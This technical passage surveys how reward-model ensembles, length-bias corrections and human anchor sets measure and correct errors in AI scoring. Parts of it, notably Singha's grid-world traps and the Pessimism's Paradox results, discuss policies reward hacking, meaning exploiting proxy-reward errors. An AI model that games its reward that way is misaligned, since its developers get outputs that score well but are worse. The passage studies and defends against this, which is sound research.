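where c is the shared error and u_j is specific to that member. With J members, the error of the average score has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J. The expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the members' scores around their average, is Var(u) × (J − 1)/J. The shared error c is missing from the second expression, so disagreement carries no information about it.

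In the terms used for the migraine answer, c includes the rater discrepancy G − H, because all members are trained on labels from the same raters. It also includes the structural discrepancy H − r*, because members of one model class approach the same r* as labels accumulate. Estimation error is partly shared and partly member-specific. Error due to the random seed differs between members, but an unlucky set of labels causes errors in every member trained on it. Resampling the comparisons for each member makes some of that error show up in the spread.

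Now let each member's error have variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between two members' errors. The sum of the errors contains J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the average error:

Var(average error) = σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

An ensemble of J members whose errors have correlation ρ is as good as J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members. With ten members and a correlation of 0.5, J_eff is 10/5.5, or about 1.8.

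| Members | Effective members, ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

The usual standard error is much too small when ensemble members share errors. For ten members with a correlation of 0.5, the member-specific variance is 0.5σ². Treating the members as independent means dividing this by ten and taking the square root, which gives a standard error of 0.22σ. The correct value is √0.55 σ, or 0.74σ, more than three times as large.

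Correlations of this size seem to be common. Kohli (2026), as summarized by Afrin and Shihab, examined nine frontier models from seven families as judges and found that together they were equivalent to about two independent votes. In Afrin and Shihab's own data, four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 votes.

We can't determine ρ from the members' scores alone. The proof closely resembles the one for the machine with friction. If we add any function h that varies between answers and averages zero to the true quality, and subtract it from every member's error, all the scores stay the same, and so does every statistic computed from them.

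Suppose three members score the long migraine answer 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8. If its true quality is 1.7, their errors are −0.1, 0 and 0.1. If its true quality is −0.5, the value of considered judgment in that example, their errors are 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. The members disagree by the same amount in both cases, so a developer needs a measurement from outside the ensemble or an assumption about the form of the shared error to tell the cases apart.

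### How much search the average can withstand

Suppose a developer samples K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. Afrin and Shihab assume that very large errors are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance v. The expected amount by which the average score overstates the chosen answer's quality, leaving out the constant offset, is then at most:

√(2v log K)

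The proof follows the same steps as the earlier limit on what M comparisons can achieve, with the error in place of the gold score. A second bound limits the quality lost by not choosing the best answer. The chosen answer scored at least as high as the best one, so its error exceeds the best answer's error by at least the difference in quality. The expected loss is therefore at most the expected gap between the largest and smallest errors among the K answers, which is at most 2√(2v log K).

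If σ is 1 and K is 100, the limit on the overstatement is 3.03 for a single reward model. For ten members with a correlation of 0.5, v is 0.55 and the limit is 2.25. Ten independent members would lower it to 0.96.

Substituting σ²/J_eff for v shows that an ensemble searching K^(J_eff) answers has the same limit as a single model searching K. Ten members whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 can therefore search about 4,300 answers before their limit reaches that of one model searching 100, while ten with independent errors could search 10²⁰.

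These are upper limits. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normal errors, the average overstatement reached at most 56% of its limit, and the average loss of quality at most 12%. The limits hold only if the errors keep the same distribution throughout the search, and that distribution may change when a policy trains against the ensemble.

Ensembles brought modest gains in a test on real answers. Afrin and Shihab formed all 31 possible ensembles from five reward models and had each ensemble choose among up to 32 answers to grade-school maths problems. The ensemble of all five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. The answers came from a small language model that was right only 3% of the time, so even a perfect scorer would often have had no correct answer to pick.

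### One outside judge, or two

A common way to measure shared error is to treat a stronger judge's scores as the truth. Suppose the judge's score is true quality plus noise η, which has variance τ² and is independent of the members' errors. Subtracting the judge's score from each member's score adds the same −η to every member's apparent error. This noise is indistinguishable from shared error, and the measured variance of the average is v + τ². With v = 0.55 and τ² = 0.4, the developer would measure 0.95. The estimate of 1.5 effective members relies on one held-out reward model, so noise in that model would make the estimate too low.

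A judge whose errors aren't independent of the ensemble's can instead make the ensemble's error look too small. Suppose the judge overrates confident answers exactly as the ensemble does, so that η = c. Subtracting its score then cancels the shared error, and the developer measures only the member-specific part, which is 0.05 for the ten members above. The same ensemble can appear to have an error variance of 0.95 or 0.05, and one judge's scores don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

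With two outside judges, or anchors, the developer can calculate the ensemble's apparent error against each one and average the product:

(average error − η₁) × (average error − η₂)

If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's, every term containing η averages to zero, leaving only v. In a simulation where the true value was 0.625, this estimate stayed within 0.002 of that value at every noise level, while the estimate from one anchor grew with the noise.

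Real anchors may not meet the condition. Afrin and Shihab recommend using two anchors that work differently, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge. When they compared two learned judges from different model families, the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If each score were true quality plus independent noise, the scores should have correlated positively because both would include the true quality. The negative correlation suggests that the assumption fails on open-ended prompts, which have no answer checker.

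The method also needs a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab used it to compute a guaranteed upper limit on the error from 80 pairs of maths answers. The estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, so the upper limit was no tighter than the one already set by the scoring scale. They calculate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs. Two anchors built from hurried raters would share the raters' mistakes, so careful human judgments are a better anchor for considered judgment. Few projects could collect careful judgments for 100,000 pairs.

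### Whether disagreement limits the error

Methods that penalize disagreement need it to be a guide to error. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, states the assumption explicitly:

average |proxy reward − true reward| ≤ f(ensemble spread, annotator spread)

Here f increases with both spreads. For the assumption to be useful, f must be small when both spreads are small. The list-formatted answers that Eisenstein and colleagues found are a counterexample to this version, because the ensemble members agreed on a reward that was too high. The inequality could still hold if f were large even when both spreads are zero, but then a small spread would be no reason to trust a score.

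Singha tested the method mainly in a grid world, where an agent moves between squares, some of which are traps that give a tempting reward but work against the true goal. The agent divides each action's estimated value by 1 plus a weighted sum of the two spreads. On the largest grid, it visited traps 274 times, compared with about 4,290 for a standard method.

The annotators were simulated, however, and one annotator's noise had a standard deviation of 1.0 on traps and 0.2 elsewhere. The other two had fixed standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. The expected variance among the three was therefore about eight times as high on traps as on other squares, so the agent could use it to detect traps. The experiment was therefore designed with the relation between disagreement and error that it needed to test. A trap that all three annotators rated equally highly would have been a better test.

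In a comparison on a small grid, the ordinary agent hit the trap 16.2 times, while an agent that used only the disagreement within its own ensemble, without annotators, hit it 4 times. Disagreement can therefore give a useful warning even when no traps are marked. Singha's stated reason for adding the annotators is that an ensemble may also agree on a misleading reward.

### The case for pessimism

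Pessimism means choosing answers by a low estimate of their quality, such as the average score minus a multiple of the spread. It works well when each ensemble member makes different errors. Banerjee and colleagues simulate a choice among three answers in which the worst has by far the noisiest score. A policy that ignored the noise ended up worse than its starting point 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for one that allowed for it. They also prove that, in their model, a policy that allows for the noise is never more likely to end up worse than its starting point than one that ignores it.

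The proof assumes that errors are independent between answers and average zero, which rules out a shared bias. With a shared bias, the same method can do harm. One version of their optimal policy multiplies an answer's original probability by a factor proportional to

exp(score / (β × variance))

where β controls how far the policy may move. Suppose β is 1 and two answers both score 2. The members differ about the first, which is good, and its variance is 1. They agree more closely about the second, which they all overrate, and its variance is 0.5. The policy multiplies the odds of the overrated answer against the good one by e^(4 − 2), or about 7.4.

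Simple averaging has been hard to beat. Eisenstein and colleagues found that it usually performed best or close to it. Subtracting the spread of the scores from their mean helped slightly with smaller models on one task, and taking the lowest score was generally worse. On the maths problems, Afrin and Shihab found no clear gain in correct answers from taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement or weighting members based on their correlations.

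A penalty for unfamiliar answers has stronger support. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The prediction error is low for familiar kinds of answer and high for unusual ones, and they subtract a multiple of it from the score. Like the variance of a Gaussian process, this penalty is meant to grow with distance from the data, so it can flag an answer that every member of an ensemble would overrate. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on answers to the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K and then picked the best of 512 answers on three benchmarks:

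| Percentage correct | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone reached 79.3% accuracy with fewer samples but became less accurate with more, so much of the 9.6-point gain comes from preventing that drop. On BigBench-Hard, choosing the most familiar answer worked better than using the reward model at all.

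Some of the benefit may come from formatting. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the penalty demotes a wrong answer that also lacks the required final line. The penalty would probably not help with the migraine answer, because long, confident answers are familiar. It could also reject a good answer for being unusual.

The 2026 evidence against caution is more limited. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) trained three policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Each policy had a different penalty for moving away from its starting point. All three were then trained further on maths problems against an ensemble of three reward models. Reward hacking, measured as the sum of the amounts by which rescaled reward exceeded rescaled accuracy, rose with the strength of the earlier penalty, from 31 to 43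 to 146.

The experiment compared only three settings, and its measure excludes every step at which the rescaled accuracy exceeded the rescaled reward, which was most of the training. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the result to a stronger penalty narrowing the range of answers a policy gives. But the randomness of the three policies' answers, measured as entropy, was almost the same before the further training, at 0.81 to 0.82. The experiment varied how closely the policies stayed to their starting point, and none of them trained with a penalty for uncertain rewards.

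## Removing length bias from reward scores without human labels

An ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share, but a developer who suspects a particular shared error can model it directly. The error most often suspected is length bias, a tendency to score longer answers higher whether or not they are better. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that the longer answer is chosen in 56–63% of comparisons in open preference datasets, and that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score.

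Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, try to remove the bias from a finished reward model without new labels or retraining. They assume that

reward(x) = calibrated reward(x) + b(length of x)

The last term is a discrepancy like Kennedy and O'Hagan's δ, but it depends on a single named feature. Huang and colleagues have no measurements of human judgment to compare the scores with, so they have to estimate b from the scores themselves.

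### From local averages to a fitted curve

The simplest version of the method uses local average scores. Suppose a 900-character answer scores 0.3 higher than a 400-character answer to the same prompt. If answers of about 900 characters score 1.3 on average and answers of about 400 score 0.8, the method attributes 0.5 of the gap to length. The corrected gap is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the shorter answer ranks higher.

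The range of lengths used for local averaging is hard to choose. A narrow range contains few answers, and a wide one mixes answers that need different corrections. For one chat model used as a scorer, local averaging lowered the RewardBench result from 71.5 to 49.9.

The main version replaces the averages with locally weighted regression. For each answer, it takes a fixed fraction of all the scored answers, those closest in length, and gives each of them the weight

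w = (1 − (d/D)³)³

where d is the difference in length and D is the largest difference in the group. An answer halfway to the edge gets a weight of 0.67, and one at the edge gets 0. The method fits a straight line to the weighted scores and reads off its value at the length in question. It then reduces the weight of answers whose scores lie far from the fit and repeats the process a few times. Doing this at every length produces a curve, b̂, and the final step is a subtraction:

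corrected reward = reward − γ b̂(length)

The constant γ is normally 1. Correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

### The assumption that identifies the bias

Two of the three assumptions Huang and colleagues make are that the data contain enough answers near every length and that the bias changes slowly as length changes. These two make it possible to estimate the average score at each length, but not to tell whether a rise in that average comes from bias or quality, which is the same ambiguity as in the machine with friction.

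The third assumption resolves it. Whatever the lengths of two answers, the expected difference in their true quality must be zero. Then, for lengths ℓ₁ and ℓ₂,

average score gap = average true gap + b(ℓ₁) − b(ℓ₂) = b(ℓ₁) − b(ℓ₂)

Under this constraint, a particular long answer can be better than a particular short one, but long answers can't be better on average. Li and Xiong's constraints on the machine restricted the discrepancy, whereas this one restricts the truth, so any part of the reward score that varies with length counts as discrepancy.

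Suppose instead that longer answers really are better. In the invented example below, true quality rises by 0.3 per hundred words on average, and the reward model adds a bias of 0.2 per hundred words.

| Length in words | True quality | Score | Score minus the average for its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| 200 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
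| 300 | 0.7 | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| 300 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

Of the 12 pairs of answers with different lengths, the original scores rank 10 correctly and overrate the longer answer in the other two. The corrected scores fix both mistakes, but they put the 100-word answer with quality 0.5 above the 300-word answer with quality 0.7. They also tie the answers in six pairs that the original scores ranked correctly. The method removed the entire rise in score of 0.5 per hundred words, including the 0.3 that reflected quality.

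Setting γ to 0.4 would remove only the bias, but we can't determine that value from the scores. The same scores could come from answers whose quality doesn't depend on length, in which case γ should be 1. If quality instead fell by 0.2 per hundred words, γ should be 1.4.

Longer answers are sometimes better. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six AI judges gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question, with typical rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74, because those answers covered more of the grading criteria. Length itself does not seem to have raised scores, since a group of writers with answers of about 520 characters scored no higher than a group with answers of about 230. A length correction fitted within each question would have removed credit for completeness. The link between length and quality is even stronger in *JudgmentBench* (2026), where the longer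 output was the one designed to be better in 99.3% of the original human comparisons. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also questions whether human preferences are independent of length, noting that users sometimes ask for longer answers.

### What the tests used as the standard

RewardBench contains 2,985 pairs of answers, with a fixed label marking the better answer in each. On this benchmark, the regression correction alone raised the scores of 33 reward models by an average of 2.93 points, and the few models that got worse lost at most about a point. Subtracting a fixed penalty per character before the regression raised the average gain to 3.11 points.

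RewardBench violates the zero-difference assumption. The shorter answer is the better one in 60% of its pairs, and in 90% of the pairs in its hardest chat subset. Huang and colleagues found the largest gain at γ = 1.4, as we would expect if better answers tend to be shorter. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the benchmark's bias towards short answers.

The second test did involve human judgment. Huang and colleagues used eight reward models with a strong length bias to rank 184 language models by their answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. They compared these rankings with AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 as the judge, and Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes. The correction generally brought the rankings closer to both. One corrected reward model reached a rank correlation of 0.975 with AlpacaEval 2 and 0.951 with the August 2024 Arena ranking. AlpacaEval 2 already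 adjusts its win rates for length, so its agreement with a length-corrected score is weaker evidence than agreement with the human votes.

For the third test, Huang and colleagues trained policies with DPO. They sampled five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as preference data. GPT-4 judged the results, again with the adjustment for length.

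| Policy and reward model | Win rate, original scores | Win rate, corrected scores | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 41.8% | 51.4% | 2,404 → 1,867 |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 41.0% | 50.5% | 2,438 → 1,858 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 62.8% | 69.5% | 2,365 → 1,798 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 63.2% | 70.5% | 2,106 → 1,780 |

No people judged these policies. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) repeated the comparison with similar models and also reported win rates without the length adjustment. The adjusted win rate rose in all four combinations, but the unadjusted win rate fell in three of them, in one case from 58.6% to 51.3%. Whether the correction improved a policy therefore depends on how much the judge should discount length, and the method assumes an answer to that question.

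### Length across prompts and within one prompt

The zero-difference assumption concerns two answers to the same prompt, but the curve comes from answers to all prompts together. The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores can therefore distort the curve.

Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words that score 1.0 and 1.1, and another has answers of 500 and 600 words that score 3.0 and 3.1. Within each prompt, the score rises by 0.1 per hundred words. A straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.48 per hundred words, mostly because the second prompt's answers are both longer and higher-scoring. Subtracting that line from the scores moves the longer answer to each prompt from 0.1 ahead to 0.38 behind.

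Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found this mismatch in practice in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They applied the regression to five reward models, each of which chose the best of 64 answers per prompt. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones best-of-N chooses between, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116. In these same-prompt comparisons, the four newer reward models now preferred shorter answers, while on grade-school maths problems all five preferred longer ones. One model's choices on the maths problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9% correct.

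Pooling may also explain an uneven result from Shinoda and colleagues on RM-Bench. In this benchmark, each right and wrong answer appears in three styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. The right answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs and the plainer style in Hard pairs. A scorer that ignored style would do equally well on both.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
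|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, original | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, corrected | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| FsfairX, original | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, corrected | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

The regression worked almost exactly as intended for GRM. It overcorrected for FsfairX, which now does much better when the right answer is the plainer one. The overall accuracy of FsfairX does not show this reversal. Right and wrong answers on this benchmark appear in the same styles, so length should hardly predict correctness, and the zero-difference assumption probably did not cause the overcorrection.

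### Errors in features nobody measured

Two answers of equal length get the same correction, so if one scores higher because it sounds more confident, it keeps its full advantage, however much data the developer uses to fit the length curve. Where confidence and length are correlated, the correction removes only the part of the confidence bias that length predicts.

Removing one bias can also make another more harmful. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token. At the strongest penalty, answers shrank from an average of 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. A likely reason is that hedging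 adds words and reward models tend to score it badly, so dropping hedges reduces the length penalty and tends to raise the reward model's score. The experiment used one policy and one reward model, and the 95% interval for the 41% accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a removed bias from one that has moved to another feature, even if the true reward of every test answer is known. In their proof, the reward model, the correction and the test answers stay the same, but the correction succeeds, shifts the bias elsewhere or removes real quality depending on the policy that training starts from. To tell these outcomes apart, developers have to optimize a policy against the corrected scores and measure other features of its answers, such as confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with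 the user). None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to tell them apart.

### More features and paired answers

Adding features to the regression is easy but has not helped much. When Huang and colleagues corrected for both length and markdown formatting, they gained 2.58 points on RewardBench, less than when they corrected for length alone.

Shinoda and colleagues instead find the neurons in the reward model whose activity correlates most with five named features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks, and fix those neurons at their median values. This avoids the large losses on Easy pairs but changes little on Hard ones, where GRM rises from 45.7% to 47.6% and FsfairX falls slightly. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits the weights of the reward model's final layer for a predefined list of attributes that includes confidence and sycophancy.

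A more fundamental change is to compare answers that have the same content but differ in one feature. This matters because, as *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) explains, a score can be statistically independent of length and still change when someone lengthens a particular answer. But rewriting an answer usually changes more than the intended feature. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) therefore rewrites each answer twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back, and compares the two rewrites so that the side effects largely cancel.

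Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, use pairs of correct maths answers, one concise and one padded. They average the difference in the reward model's internal activity between the two, then remove that direction from the model's activity whenever it scores an answer. The method assumes only that the padding adds nothing, so longer answers can still be better in general. Several newer reward models penalized long answers in the tests, probably because their developers had curated the training data against verbosity. The same technique reduced biases against hedging and towards certain answer positions, but did little to reduce sycophancy or preferences for particular models' writing styles. In the later test on AlpacaEval prompts, by some of the same researchers, it reduced the within-prompt correlation with length for all five reward models and improved the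 answers chosen by four of them.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge such pairs for five features: length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Adding a feature made people slightly less likely to prefer an answer, with an average correlation of −0.12, but made a strong reward model more likely to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.36. The researchers then retrained reward models on pairs in which they had added the feature to the rejected answer. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but it rose for lists and sycophancy because the reward models had not favoured these features more than people did.

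*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds training pairs labelled as ties, each made by matching a question with two answers that do not address it. The reward model should then learn to ignore the remaining differences between the answers, without anyone having to list them.

Other methods search for the features that influence reward scores. *UNMASK* (2026) recovered length and formatting shortcuts from RewardBench 2 without instructions to look for them. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose reasons why one answer outscored another, such as a particular turn of phrase. It tests each proposal by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. After training, between 38% and 48% of proposals changed both scores in the predicted direction. These tests identify features that the reward model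 rewards, but they cannot establish whether it should reward them. He and colleagues therefore select the features that appear unrelated to quality, then retrain the reward model to ignore them. This selection requires a judgment about quality, as does Huang and colleagues' assumption about length.

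## Correcting AI judges with a small set of human ratings

Huang and colleagues had to assume how quality varies with length because they had only the reward model's scores. The same problem arises with AI judges that compare pairs of answers. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) model each answer's apparent quality as θ + cx, where θ is true quality, x is a feature such as elaboration, and c is the judge's bias towards that feature. The comparisons provide information only about this sum, just as measurements of the machine with friction provide information only about the sum of the line and the discrepancy. In tests on 48 sets of judgments, the comparisons contained no information about c, and collecting 26 times as many didn't help.

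A developer can get this information from a human anchor set, a small set of answers that both the judge and trusted people have rated. Comparing them shows where the judge's ratings differ from people's, at least for answers like those in the set.

### A regression for the gap

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* assumes that every answer has a human score Zʰ, which nobody observes directly, and that the judge's score is

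Zˡ = βZʰ + γᵀX

X lists features of the answer, such as its length, and γ has one coefficient for each feature. The term γᵀX is the discrepancy, and β allows the judge's scores to be more or less spread out than people's.

People and judges give ratings on an ordered scale, such as 0 to 4, or "A wins, tie, B wins". The chance that a person's rating falls below level k is σ(α_k − Zʰ), where the α_k are cutoffs between levels. The judge has its own cutoffs. Fitting the model takes three steps:

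1. Find the probability that the judge gives each rating, either from its output probabilities or, if it reasons before answering, by asking it 50 times.
2. Find the scores Zˡ and cutoffs that best reproduce those probabilities. With only two possible ratings, Zˡ is simply the log-odds.
3. Substitute Zʰ = (Zˡ − γᵀX)/β, and choose β, γ and the human cutoffs that make the actual human ratings most probable.

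Suppose a judge picks a long answer over a short one 60% of the time, so Zˡ is 0.41. If β is 1, the human cutoff is 0, the length coefficient is −0.5 and the answers differ in length by one standard deviation, then Zʰ is 0.91. The model predicts that 71% of people prefer the long answer.

With enough labels, each estimated coefficient is approximately normally distributed around its true value, so a p-value can be computed for the hypothesis that the coefficient is zero. The paper starts with 47 features, from word count to an AI rating of creativity, and merges strongly correlated ones. It then adjusts the p-values, because testing dozens of features would otherwise produce false positives.

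The data were 2,780 human-rated answers from BigGen Bench and 5,000 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena. On Chatbot Arena, three features had significant coefficients for all six judges:

| Judge | Text length | Creativity and engagement | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.54 | −0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.02 | −0.64 | 0.50 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −1.17 | −0.78 | 0.66 |
| Prometheus-v2 | −1.20 | −0.77 | 0.62 |
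| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.61 | −1.10 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −2.05 | −1.27 | 0.74 |

A negative coefficient means people valued the feature more than the judge did. On BigGen Bench, the length coefficients were also negative for every judge, from −0.39 to −0.83. When the researchers split the Chatbot Arena questions by type, they found no significant gaps on technical ones, though the smaller sample made gaps harder to detect.

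### Gaps that may not be biases

The negative length coefficients are surprising, since judges have a reputation for favouring long answers. When Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content, it picked the more elaborate one every time. Both results can be true because the regression measures the judge's preference for length relative to people's, and Chatbot Arena's voters may like long answers even more than the judge does.

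Random error in the judge's scores could also produce a negative coefficient, because the model has no term for it. Suppose a judge has no length bias but measures the human score with random error, and people tend to prefer longer answers. Among answers with the same judge score, the longer ones have higher human scores on average, so the regression gives a negative γ, as if the judge undervalued length. In a linear version of the fit, suppose the human score and the error both have variance 1, and length has a correlation of 0.3 with the human score. The estimated γ is −0.33, although the true value is 0. Doubling the variance of the error doubles the estimate to −0.66.

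The coefficients in the table tend to grow together, which may be because each judge's coefficients share a divisor. Each coefficient is the weight of a feature in predicting human ratings, divided by the weight of the judge's score, with the sign reversed. If a judge's score predicts human ratings poorly, its weight is small, which inflates all of that judge's coefficients. But judges that have the same biases and differ in the spread of their scores would produce the same pattern.

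The paper's controlled tests don't establish why the judge and people differ. In one, the researchers subtracted a formatting feature from the judge's scores, and its estimated coefficient fell by exactly 1.00. This had to happen, because the regression can cancel the subtraction perfectly. In another, they told GPT-4o-mini to mark down answers with headers. The coefficient on headers fell from −0.36 to −1.01, but the one on lists fell much further, from −0.17 to −3.06. The paper describes its coefficients as associations, not causal effects, and associations are enough to correct the judge's scores on similar answers.

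A basic correction needs few human labels. When the model used no features and fitted only β and the cutoffs to 20 to 320 labels, it predicted human ratings better than the raw judge did. Identifying which features matter takes many more labels. With a tenth of the data, the tests detected only 14% of the gaps on BigGen Bench that were significant in the full data, and 8% of those on Chatbot Arena.

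A few labels can also show whether to apply a correction. Xu and colleagues apply theirs only if it agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected judge does. With ten anchors, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but it applied a helpful one only 34% of the time. With 40 anchors, that rose to 59%.

### A straight line, a panel of judges and internal activations

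The simplest correction in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* ignores the answer's features and predicts the human score y from the judge's score j:

y = α + βj + noise

With 100 anchors, the fitted values were α = 1.10 and β = 0.86, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.48. A judge score of 3 becomes 3.68, give or take about half a point. The slope β is how much the expected human score rises when the judge's score rises by one point, and α is the line's value at j = 0. α measures how harsh the judge is only when β is 1.

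The paper interprets a β far below 1 as a sign that the judge squeezes its scores towards the middle of the scale, but squeezing raises β. If the judge's score j is always 1.5 + 0.5y, then y = −3 + 2j, so β is 2. Random error in the judge's scores pulls β down. A β near zero means that the scores contain almost no information about human ratings, so no correction of this kind can help.

In the paper's test, GPT-4 ratings stood in for human ratings, and a formula generated the judge's scores. A straight-line correction reduced the average error from 0.74 points to 0.36 with 100 anchors, and the error was still 0.36 with 1,500. The formula included a curve that a straight line can't follow. With a flexible neural network, the error fell from 0.34 with 100 anchors to 0.32 with 1,500.

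*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combines many judges and begins with position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. It adds a position term b to an answer's log-odds when that answer comes first and subtracts b when it comes second. Suppose a judge picks answer A 80% of the time when A comes first and 50% when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0, so A's lead is their average, 0.69, and b is half their difference, also 0.69. Estimating b requires no human labels, because the order varies while the answers stay the same.

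They then need human comparisons to get from the judges' preferences to people's. In the simplest version, people's scores are a multiple of the judges' consensus, so only that multiple has to be learned. Let Δ be the loss that remains because the consensus is wrong about people. With N items and n human comparisons, the expected loss above the minimum is approximately:

human comparisons only: (N − 1)/(2n)

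judges' consensus, rescaled: Δ + 1/(2n)

The two types of error are estimation error, which shrinks with more labels, and structural error, which doesn't. For 20 items and a Δ of 0.01, the consensus has a lower error than the alternative with 300 comparisons (0.012 against 0.032) but a higher error with 3,000 (0.010 against 0.003). The errors are equal at 900 comparisons.

Cai and colleagues therefore use the data to determine how much weight to give the judges. In a test on Chatbot Arena with only 2,000 machine judgments, the fixed consensus hardly improved as human comparisons accumulated, while the adaptive version did. These tests compared whole chatbots, so the method improved the ranking of models but did not correct the scores of individual answers.

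In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) add a vector to the judge's activations at one layer, leaving its weights unchanged, to try to match the full distribution of human ratings for each item. To test whether such a vector could work in principle, they first computed one for each test item from that item's own human ratings. These vectors reduced the average distance between the judge's ratings and people's from 0.565 to 0.179, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 0.83 means no overlap.

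Those ratings aren't available for a new item, so a small linear model has to predict the vector. This reached 0.352, compared with 0.377 for the best method that adjusts only the judge's output. The judge's activations can therefore produce ratings much closer to people's, but predicting which correction a new item needs is hard. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out judges that developers can reach only through an API.

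### An unbiased average without a model of the gap

If the goal is only to find the average human rating of a model's answers, there is no need to model the discrepancy. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) combines a large machine-scored sample with a small human-scored one. For an average, the formula is:

estimate = average judge score in the large sample + average of (human − judge) in the small sample

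The judge's expected score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, however biased the judge is. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) states the main condition, that both samples come from the same population. With N answers in the large sample and n in the small one,

standard error = √[Var(judge)/N + Var(human − judge)/n]

Suppose an AI judge scores 10,000 answers on a five-point scale, with an average of 3.90 and a standard deviation of 0.8. People and the judge both rate another 200 answers. On these, the human ratings average 0.35 lower than the judge's, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6. The estimated average human rating is 3.90 − 0.35 = 3.55. Its standard error is √(0.64/10,000 + 0.36/200) = 0.043, which gives a 95% interval from 3.47 to 3.63.

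If human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0, the mean of the 200 ratings alone would have a standard error of 0.071. Reaching 0.043 without the judge would take about 536 ratings. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction R², the share of the variance in human ratings that the judge's scores explain. Here R² is 0.64, close to the 63% reduction from 536 ratings to 200.

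The judge's scores alone would give an estimate of 3.90 with a standard error of only 0.008, even though the estimate is wrong by 0.35. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found that 95% intervals computed this way contained the true value in none of 50 runs. Correcting the average and allowing for uncertainty in the correction raised coverage to about 95%.

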